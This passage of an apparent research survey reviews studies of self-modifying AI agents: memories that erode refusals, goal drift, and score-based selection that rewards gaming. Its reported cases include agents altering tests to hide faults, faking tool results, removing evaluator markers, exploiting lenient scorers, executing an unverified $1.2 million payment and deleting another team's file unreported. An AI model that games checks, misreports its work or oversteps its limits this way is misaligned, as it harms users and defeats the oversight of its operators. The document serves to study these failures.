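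The untrained base models averaged 7.5% across all seven benchmarks, and the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Models trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 led the first published results with 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists newer scores of 32.9% for Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The base models reached 18.1% without any training when their prompts included worked examples, so the early scores are less impressive than they look. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, mostly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers, and the best agents have now passed that mark.

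Agents that train other models do best on narrow targets. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions. Google's own version scored 67%, although it had to be good at many other things too.

Scaffold changes can also make a frozen model better at training other models. *TrainExplorer* reports that an agent using GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in the ordinary Claude Code scaffold and 39.0% in the paper's own scaffold, which supplies a library of over 300 research papers and changes one part of the training procedure at a time. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold with set workflows for preparing data, training and evaluation. GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% in this scaffold, up from 19.0% in OpenAI's standard one. A self-rewriting agent with access to a GPU could therefore improve its scaffold, use it to train a model, and add that model to its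 tools. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) goes further by generating practice tasks from which models can learn to do post-training.

V*(W) does not limit a newly trained model, but that model's own ceiling may be far lower than V*(W). The models in PostTrainBench are much smaller than the agents training them, so a successful run gives the agent a specialised helper rather than a successor. To raise its general ceiling, an agent would have to train a model better than itself, which would probably also require better pretraining methods.

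The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to improve the procedure that trains a small language model, provides some evidence of how well agents can improve model training. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed about 41% of the gap to the human record in a day and 81.7% in 8.7 days. Opus 5 came next with 53.6%. The speedrun is a small, well-defined problem with a clear score. Owen (2026) addresses the broader question in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and answers no, based on early results from the InnovationEval benchmark.

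### Training on the agent's own output

An agent's notes and records can also become training data for the model that produced them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system that does this deliberately. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications. A short training run on that list updates the model's weights. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy determines which self-edits count as good. Further training on the good ones teaches the model to write more useful training data.

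Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of these questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding implications written by the model itself to the training text raised accuracy to 39.7%, and using implications from the much larger GPT-4.1 instead raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of learning to write self-edits, Qwen reached 47.0% with its own implications.

SEAL also chose settings for test-time training, a temporary update of the weights for the task at hand, on a set of visual puzzles. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved none of the puzzles from examples in its context. With SEAL, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer. The test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with well-chosen training settings, so it is limited evidence that weight updates can achieve more than context does.

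When SEAL absorbed a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it did not collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Updates that improve a model on new material can therefore make it worse on old material. The test covered only factual questions, so it doesn't show whether a model's refusals would weaken in the same way. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to SEAL that measures forgetting before accepting an edit, and rejects or scales down edits that cause too much of it.

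Once any such update takes effect, the old ceiling V*(W) no longer applies. An inspector who compares weights would notice SEAL's lasting updates but miss test-time training if the agent had already discarded the temporary weights.

Several recent systems alternate between updating the scaffold and updating the weights. *Co-Harness* improves the scaffold, then trains the model on the resulting runs. *HarnessX* argues for combining the two because a small frozen model eventually has all the tools it can use, while a model trained in a fixed scaffold may gain abilities that the scaffold never uses.

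Whether an improvement ends up in the weights or the scaffold depends on the training method. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) cites work in which training on an agent's best runs moved the scaffold's gains into the weights. In its own experiments, the written rules stayed in the context during training, and the knowledge stayed in the scaffold. This matters for rollback because if the model has absorbed a bad rule from its notes, deleting the note will not remove the rule from the model. The choice of runs matters too. *CoTrace* (2026) found that weight updates helped with one way of assembling the training data but not with another.

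Hebbar and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between scaffold edits and weight updates. Their system edited the scaffold until progress stalled, then began training gpt-oss-120b. Besides the legal task, they had it write a fast GPU program and clean up noisy measurements of gene activity. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Task | Original scaffold | Scaffold edits only | Scaffold edits and weight updates |
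|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| GPU program, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Gene activity, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Their results don't support their conclusion that weight updates supply knowledge that no scaffold can. The gain on gene activity came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Any scaffold could have contained those lines, so the frozen model stalled below its best possible score because the search missed them. The experiment also didn't give scaffold editing the extra computation that training received. On the legal task, the reward for training came from running candidate programs on the test cases themselves, so 70.1% probably overstates how well the agent would do on new cases. The twelvefold speedup of the GPU program is better evidence for their conclusion,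 though a frozen model could load and reuse that program once it existed.

### What a freeze would have to cover

To freeze the system, an operator would first have to fix which models and versions the scaffold can call. The operator should enforce those limits through credentials. In PostTrainBench, a written ban did not prevent the violation, but a grading key that worked only for the grading model would have.

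The operator would also have to prevent the agent from training models by denying it access to model weights, fine-tuning services and large amounts of computation. Small models are harder to rule out, since a coding agent can train a classifier on an ordinary processor during legitimate work. The operator would also need a rule for logs, because a frozen agent's logs can become training data for its next version. When upgrading the model, the operator would have to treat the new model and the existing scaffold as a new system, and either test them together or go back to the original scaffold.

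One reply is that most agents already face such limits. Many use their model through a commercial API and cannot access its weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in a sandbox with time limits and restricted network access. Developers' official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, according to Rank and colleagues, and pretraining a leading model takes far more. This is a good answer to the worry that an ordinary agent will train its own successor, but a weaker one for small models, since the GPU time for one PostTrainBench run costs at most about $30. It doesn't address stronger models that an agent can call over the internet, or upgrades, which operators make on purpose. Where the limits do work, they depend on budgets, credentials and sandboxes, all of which an operator can loosen while the weights stay frozen.

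## How goals change when only memory and instructions change

Even if an operator freezes the weights of every model an agent can call and blocks the agent from training new ones, the agent can still edit the text those models read. Some of that text determines the agent's goals.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, describes agents built around a language model that keep files of ordinary sentences, which serve as their beliefs, desires and plans. A sentence works as a desire because the scaffold includes it in the model's input whenever the model has to make a plan. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, each agent began with a short backstory giving its occupation, relationships and goals. The program recorded the agent's experiences and passed the important ones to the model, which wrote a plan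 for the next day.

An instruction file included in every call states what the agent should pursue, but scaffolds can also hold objectives less openly. A remembered rule of thumb, such as "customers give high ratings after refunds", states only a fact, but an agent that seeks high ratings will act on it. A plan can carry an objective from one call to the next. If an agent writes "finish the migration tonight" in one call and later sees the plan without the discussion behind it, it may skip a backup that would take until morning, even though it never decided in any single call that speed mattered more than the data.

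### When an agent would protect its own goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true. In one of their models, the agent chooses at each step both what to do in the world and which utility function (its rule for scoring outcomes) it will have at the next step. They conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how a modification will change its later behaviour and judges that future by its current utility function.

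Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each future reward counts for 10% less than the one before, so a steady reward of r per move is worth 10r. Playing chess normally and earning 0.5 per move is then worth 5. After the change, the agent has no reason to play well and might earn only 0.1 per move by the original standard. If the agent uses the new function to evaluate the change, it expects 10 and submits the command. If it uses its present function, it expects only 1, which is less than the 5 from normal play, so it keeps playing chess.

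The theorem also assumes that the agent always picks the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped this assumption. If each choice may fall short of the best by up to ε, and γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the chess example), then the value that self-modification can cost the agent from step t onwards is at worst

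min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

With ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23, and the maximum of 10 by step 67. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future, so a change that will do great damage later looks like a tiny mistake today. An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs or values does not deteriorate like this. These figures are worst cases for an agent that can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects, so they don't predict how fast a real agent would drift.

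Agents built on language models need not meet Everitt's conditions. When such an agent writes a memory, the model produces text that seems useful for the current task. Nothing in the usual loop makes it predict how a later call, working on something else, will interpret that text. The agent also has no fixed utility function for judging such a prediction, because its goals depend on both the weights and the text it is editing. Models can still deliberately preserve a goal when they have one. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted models to be misaligned and found that they often wrote their goal into memory. A later, ordinary agent picked up the goal and carried it out in 58% of runs when the original prompt had stated the goal, and in 18% when it had described only values.

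### Memories that weaken refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that goals can shift without anyone intending it. The paper uses "misevolution" for harmful behaviour that arises from an agent's own self-improvement, without an attacker. In one experiment, the researchers ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws strategies from its past attempts, for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model. They then put the strategies into the agent's context and asked it to write harmful code, using requests from the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

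Without memories, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With memories and the same weights, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded. In the remaining 25% of cases, it neither refused nor gave the attacker what he wanted, so the drop in refusals somewhat overstates the harm.

Surprisingly, lessons from repairing ordinary bugs made the model more likely to write malware. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without examining it critically. They compared the agent with one that had no memory, so any long block of technical text might have had part of the same effect. When they added an instruction to treat the memories as references and decide independently, attack success fell to 13.1% and refusals rose to 66.9%. The instruction is easy to add, but it restored only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points by which refusals had fallen.

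In a second set of experiments, on rules of thumb, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the history, none of the seven models tested did anything unsafe. Telling the models to treat memories as references lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

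In those cases the researchers had written the history. To see how such a rule might arise by itself, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent on ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund sometime after round 50, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. It then began to act on that conclusion. The tests were too far apart to show how many rounds the change took, but one incident seems to have been enough to start it.

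Safety declined gradually when Shao and colleagues trained the weights instead. They ran Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on them, for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models, and measured the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Part of the contrast may come from their use of smoothed curves, which would hide a small jump. The models and tests were also different. Still, a single memory could plausibly change behaviour abruptly, because an agent can retrieve it in full on the next task, while one training step changes the weights only slightly.

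The damage from training was harder to undo. After self-training, a computer-use agent stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. A round of extra safety training raised one evolved model's safe rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it evolved. With frozen weights, an operator who notices bad memories can at least delete them.

### Newer models

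These results might have reflected the weaknesses of 2025 models, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on eleven newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from five of them, without and with the misleading history.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
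| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Qwen3-max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Each field has only about ten cases, so a difference of ten points is a single case. The change in service is clear even with so few cases, since every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from almost no unsafe responses to at least 90%. Adding a warning to the prompt had inconsistent effects. It cut GPT-5.2's unsafe response rate from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in service, and two other models became less safe in sales.

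Other researchers have found a similar effect with more ordinary memories. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tracks agents with eight memory designs over many independent office tasks, and reports that safety violations increase as harmless memories accumulate. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) finds that personal memories make agents easier to attack in most categories of harm, even though nobody planted anything in those memories. The effect was largest in agents that retrieved detailed episodes and smallest in Mem0, a system that stores more abstract memories.

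### From a single request to a standing goal

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that short, abstract notes also cause problems for agents, because summarising often removes the conditions under which an instruction made sense.

Researchers asked agents to do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent stopped to ask for confirmation, the simulated user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note to its memory. In a new session with that note loaded, it faced a task with much higher stakes. A model judge rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. In one of the later tasks, an agent sent a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account.

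Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in under 1% of episodes. With notes they had written themselves, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks. The chores all involved code, but the notes were about as harmful in everyday matters. They also led agents to skip safety checks that would not have interrupted the user, though the user had never asked for this.

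Liang and colleagues explain this with a minimal example. Suppose acting without asking is right in the original situation c₀ and wrong everywhere else. A full note records (act, c₀), while a condensed note records only (act). An agent that follows its notes exactly makes no mistakes with the full note. With the condensed one, it acts wrongly whenever the new situation x differs from c₀, so its error rate is P(x ≠ c₀), or 95% if 95% of later tasks are of another kind. A judge compared 599 real notes with the instructions behind them and rated 93% as broader than the instructions.

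Agents can also overgeneralise from an accurate record. When Liang and colleagues loaded the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, the rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60% for the same two models, even though the transcript made clear that the user had been talking about a clean-up.

In a variation that bears more directly on goals, a preference meant for one task became an objective of the agent without anyone choosing it. The user said only "you should prioritize speed here". Depending on the model, 77% to 99% of the resulting notes recorded speed as a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 tied it to that task. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped a safety check in 72% of the coding tasks where it could have run one itself.

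The same thing happened with working methods. Agents repaired a series of outdated tests for software that was correct, and wrote down the procedure. They then encountered correct tests that had caught real faults, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to unknown users. Agents with their notes altered the test to hide the fault in 33 of 60 episodes, compared with none of 15 for agents without memory.

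ImpossibleBench's tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. Notes from legitimate repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate on this benchmark from 29% to 74%. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only four points, and the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the five models in this experiment, went from 18% to 19%.

The scenarios were simulations built to expose this failure, and the scaffold loaded every note, relevant or not. Real agents that retrieve notes selectively would presumably do better. The two studies probably measured different failures, which would explain their apparent conflict over abstract notes. Detailed personal memories may make a harmful request look legitimate, while condensed procedural notes lose the conditions on when they apply. If so, no single level of detail would be safe for both kinds of note.

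### Goal drift in long runs

An agent can also drift from its goal within one long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) designed the standard test for this in *Technical Report*. An agent manages a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt sets a goal, such as maximising profit. Emails and news items then push it towards a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, without instructing it to switch. The drift score compares how the agent spends its budget with and without this pressure. If 80% of the money goes to suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

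All four models drifted somewhat from their goals. With a plainly worded profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding a reminder that profit was the "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini, an old model included for comparison. They then had newer models continue from the transcript of GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept departing from the assigned goal. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 kept to the goal consistently across all the trading experiments.

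An operator who upgrades an agent's model but keeps the logs of its old runs creates roughly the same situation. The result has limits, though. The takeover test used only one transcript, and in related tests some models bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the old ones, which looks more like a failure to finish the task than a change of goal. Most models also recovered in a second environment, where the agent triaged emergency room patients.

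Agents drift more easily in some directions than in others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) finds that coding agents readily abandon an instruction that conflicts with security or privacy, but resist pressure to give up security or privacy. Violations tended to increase as context accumulated. The frozen weights seem to bias the agent towards values it learned in training, which is reassuring if those values are good and the written instruction is bad. But an attacker who can add comments to the code can exploit this bias by inventing a security concern to get the agent to disregard its legitimate instructions.

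Examples in the context may also affect behaviour well beyond their subject. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work by Nikita Afonin and colleagues reporting that narrow examples in the context can do this too, without any training. The worry for a self-rewriting agent is that its memory could fill with successful shortcuts, each minor, that together encourage misbehaviour in everything else it does.

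### Restoring the old instructions

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original instructions reverses the drift in behaviour that followed a change to them. GPT-4.1 mini began with a self-description that called for careful, thorough answers. Tallam replaced that description with one that called for concise, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under it, and then restored the original while keeping the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers to five difficult work questions, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix.

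The experiment measures hysteresis, a term from physics for an effect that remains after its cause has gone. The hysteresis ratio is the drift left after the reversal divided by the total drift before it, so 0 means full recovery and 1 means none. On a scale from 1 to 7, the decisive style scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original description:

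(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift remained, but the fraction varied by measure. It was about 0.65 for the tendency to act at once and 0.94 for thoroughness, which barely recovered.

Tallam calls the experiment preliminary, and it used only one family of models. The result also has a simpler explanation than a lasting change in the agent's character. The memories came from users who had explicitly asked for speed, for example by saying that momentum mattered more to their team than completeness. An agent that remembers such a request and gives a quick answer may just be doing what its users want. To separate the two explanations, Tallam would have needed to test an agent that heard the same requests but kept its careful self-description throughout. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 0.68 is due to the temporary edit.

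Menon and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that past behaviour can outweigh present instructions. They had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason before answering. Restoring an instruction file may therefore be enough to restore the original goal in some agents but not in others, even if nobody meant to change anything else.

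### Are goals in plain language safer?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are optimistic about language agents because these agents keep their goals in text. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that people lose control of an advanced AI. Assuming such an AI exists, Carlsmith gave a 0.4 chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, 0.65 that some systems then seek power, 0.4 that this permanently disempowers humanity, and 0.95 that this would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents should lower this estimate by roughly a factor of ten.

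They argue that plain-language goals avoid three problems of systems trained by reward. First, designers often fail to express what they want as a reward. To teach an agent to stack a red block on another block, designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and it learned to flip the block over. Second, training can instil the wrong goal even when the reward is right. An agent that collected shields to protect itself from monsters kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. Third, nobody can easily read a goal off a network's weights. With a language agent, a designer can write the goal down, the agent can tell ends from means, and anyone can inspect the file containing the goal.

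Clearer wording reduced drift in the trading experiments, so written goals do affect behaviour. Shao and colleagues traced the customer-service collapse to one refund by reading the logs, which would have been much harder if the lesson had been stored in the model's weights.

The claim about ends and means is less well supported. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, speed was a means of getting through one chore, but the agents wrote it down as a goal for all future work. This is very close to the mistake with the shields, except that it happened in a notebook instead of in training. Writing a goal in English doesn't stop an agent from generalising it wrongly, because the agent still has to decide which situations the sentence covers.

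The file of goals also doesn't contain everything that directs the agent. SE-Agent's strategies were about fixing software, and a reviewer would have found nothing in them that favoured malware. Even when notes did look too broad, how overbroad a judge found them did not consistently predict how unsafely the agents behaved. A reader on the Alignment Forum also noted that the discussion of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument had paid little attention to attacks on the underlying model, which has to interpret the file.

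The argument concerns advanced systems that might seek power, while most of the failures described here involve refunds, payments and software tests, so none of these experiments tests it at full scale. The evidence still suggests that a factor of ten is too generous. Plain-language goals help people see what an agent has written down about its aims, but they offer less assurance about what it will do.

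### How firmly trained dispositions hold

Tallam thinks that for now, a model's training usually prevails over shallow edits to its self-description. SE-Agent gives this some support, since it still declined most harmful requests even after its refusals had nearly halved. The written text had much more influence on how agents handled refunds and confirmations, perhaps because training cannot settle those in advance. Refusing to write malware is nearly always right, but whether to ask before acting depends on the user and the stakes, and a good assistant has to trust some of what the user says about them.

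Resistance also varies widely between models, and a model's success on one test poorly predicts its success on another. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored every misleading history in Liu and colleagues' cases, yet when it took over a drifting investment fund, it often recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it properly. Fable 5's notes about repairing tests barely increased its cheating. But with notes from users who had suffered from uncritical feedback, it found flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without them.

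Self-editing can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own SOUL files, which hold the core instructions in the OpenClaw framework. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks' success rate fell for all four models, from 53% to 33% for the weakest, although for two of them the difference was a single attack. This is probably because the agent had absorbed the forum's many discussions about security. If users had spent those two days praising the agent for speed, the rewritten file might have made it less safe.

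Agents that started with a strongly security-minded SOUL file mostly didn't change it. This came from the file's wording, though it looks a little like the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted. An agent with the same weights but looser instructions was more willing to rewrite them.

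## What selection on a score builds into the scaffold

Notes and instruction files change an agent's goals through the text its model reads. A self-rewriting agent can also acquire an aim that nobody has written down. Its loop tries many versions of the scaffold, scores each one and keeps the best, so the scaffold gradually gains properties that raise the score, including some its developers never wanted.

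Suppose the loop has produced two variants of a coding agent. Variant A solves 60% of the test tasks honestly. Variant B solves only 50% honestly, but on another 15% it gets the evaluator to record a pass without doing the work. A scores 60% and B scores 65%, so the loop keeps B. The agent now solves ten percentage points fewer tasks than A would have and fakes some of its results, although no prompt included an instruction to cheat and the weights are the same.

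The loop ranks variants by the share of tasks they really solve plus the share they game, while users care only about the share really solved. The exploit also tends to last, because removing it from B without changing anything else would lower the score from 65% to 50%, and a loop that accepts only improvements would reject that edit. If the system picks parents by score, the exploit also gives B more descendants. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, a childless agent that scores 65% has a selection weight of 0.82, but B's weight would be 0.50 if its score counted only the tasks it really solved.

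Researchers call this reward hacking. Unlike overfitting, it earns credit for tasks that the scaffold hasn't solved. Selection can also do damage without cheating, because the loop accepts edits based only on what the evaluator measures. If the evaluator doesn't measure refusals, an edit that gains two points passes just as easily when it also halves the refusal rate.

### Refusals lost to a voting step

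Shao and colleagues found a case of this second kind with AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. They started with a workflow of one step, in which Qwen2.5-72B writes an answer, and let AFlow revise it for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises. They then tested the original workflow and the best new one on the harmful requests from RedCode-Gen. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

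The winning workflow, which looks harmless, generates three answers independently, and a voting step then picks one. The voting step's preference for the fullest answer is sensible for programming exercises, but when the request is for malware, it favours the most harmful answer. In one case, the voting step passed over a program that only printed messages imitating an attack and chose working malware instead.

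A rough calculation suggests how this could happen. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the voting step never picks a refusal when it has an alternative, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues observed. The match is probably partly luck, because some requests are more blatant than others, so the attempts can't be fully independent. Still, the model need not have become more likely to write malware on any single attempt. The scaffold may have made three attempts at each request and discarded the refusals.

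Telling the voting step to pay attention to safety raised refusals only to 13.1%, and 77.5% of attacks still succeeded. Three attempts should include a refusal at least as often as a single attempt refuses, so a voting step that chose a refusal whenever it had one could have brought the rate back to 36% or more. The experiment covers one search with one fairly old model. An engineer could easily have designed the same vote by hand, and the mistake was to adopt it on its coding score alone.

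### Tools that worked the first time

Selection is cruder in a tool library, where a tool stays because it worked on its first task. Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks to test what happens when the second task is riskier. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive file and may save a tool for doing so. In the second task, the archive might be malicious, and a carelessly written tool could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

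On average across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about half of the unsafe cases (34.5% of all cases), the saved tool was faulty. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent skipped a check that the new situation required. In a separate demonstration, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

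The tool had done exactly what the first task asked, so it would have passed a test based on that task. It is less clear how much of the 65.5% is due to reuse, because models often write insecure code anyway and there is no baseline from agents that wrote fresh code for the second task.

Agents were even less careful with tools made from other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When it was instructed to assess the project's safety first, its refusal rate rose to 69.0%. So the model could recognise many of the dangers, but the original scaffold did not prompt it to check for them.

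### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues found outright gaming when they applied the Darwin Gödel Machine to a safety problem. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes faked tool use, writing out a test command and a report that all the tests had passed when it had run nothing. The researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve a scaffold that prevented this.

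They tested each new agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent got up to one point for showing no faked tool use, and up to one more if every call to the model involved a real tool. The scaffold recorded special markers whenever a tool ran. The evaluator detected fakes by looking for those markers in the model's ordinary text, where they could appear only if the model was imitating a tool. The final score, out of 2.0, was the average over the three tasks.

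Over 150 iterations, the best honest agent reached 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logs, and it removed some of the output that was faked when no tool had run. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still had the original fault. The evaluator missed the fault because the agent had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

Zhang and colleagues classify this as objective hacking, and it matches the example of variants A and B, since the agent that didn't fix the problem outscored the one that partly did. It is harder to tell whether the model meant to cheat, because a comment in the new code describes the edit as a move to a structured log format, which is an ordinary change for a programmer to make. A loop that keeps high scorers will keep an accidental exploit as readily as a deliberate one, and monitoring the model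 for bad intentions might miss the accidental one.

The agents could not see the evaluator's code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed the evaluation more often when they could see it, but don't give the size of the difference. They caught this case by reading the code. They also warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. One incident doesn't establish that this will happen, but anyone who looked only at the scores would naturally have chosen the agent with the perfect score.

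### Four gamed scorers

More recent models find such gaps quickly. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that searches for solutions to open problems in mathematics, physics and engineering. In each attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes and tests code for up to an hour, and a program then scores the result. Over six days in October 2026, the system improved on the best published results for four problems in quantum information. Its agents also gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within a single iteration.

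One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add ten-digit numbers. After two and a half minutes, an agent reported a network with one parameter. It had moved four others to a place where the scorer did not count them, and a stricter count gave five. Another agent was searching telescope data for planets, which cause regular dips in a star's brightness. It noted in its notebook that the scorer set no limit on the credit for single dips and pairs of dips. It then submitted 240 single dips and 39 pairs, none of which repeated often enough to show a regular orbit. In an earlier round of the same search, agents had submitted instrument glitches as planets. In the fourth case, a scoring formula for quantum codes gave more credit to an unconfirmed code than to a confirmed one.

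In two of the four cases the agents disclosed the exploit themselves, once when asked about risks for a reviewer and once in the notebook. Agents also reported faults in the scoring software that they could have kept quiet about. Ganesan concludes that reading the notebooks is a low-effort way to catch gaming, but he did not search the records systematically, so some cases may have gone unnoticed.

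Of 104 attempts, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, but eight of those 39, about one in five, owed their gain wholly or partly to flaws in a scorer that Ganesan later had to fix. He says it helped most to add a second score on data that no agent could see and to try to fool the scorer before trusting it. However, a second score works only where there is hidden data, and for problems with an exact checker, the public and private scores came from the same program.

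All of this gaming occurred in proposed solutions. The system can also rewrite its own scaffold, but its only completed attempt consisted of four written tips. These doubled the cost for a tiny gain and failed the admission test, so every discovery came from the original scaffold. The Infinity Machine is therefore evidence about how readily a current model produces exploits. If its agents had proposed scaffold edits against equally lenient scorers, the edits available for selection would have included plenty of exploits.

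A score can mislead even without any dishonesty. In one run where agents chose the problem and wrote the scorer themselves, the scorer gave worse results higher scores, and none of the automatic checks detected the error.

### How much the frozen model matters

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, gives agents ordinary tasks that can be completed by a forbidden shortcut. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages results across 25 scenarios, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a much higher rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

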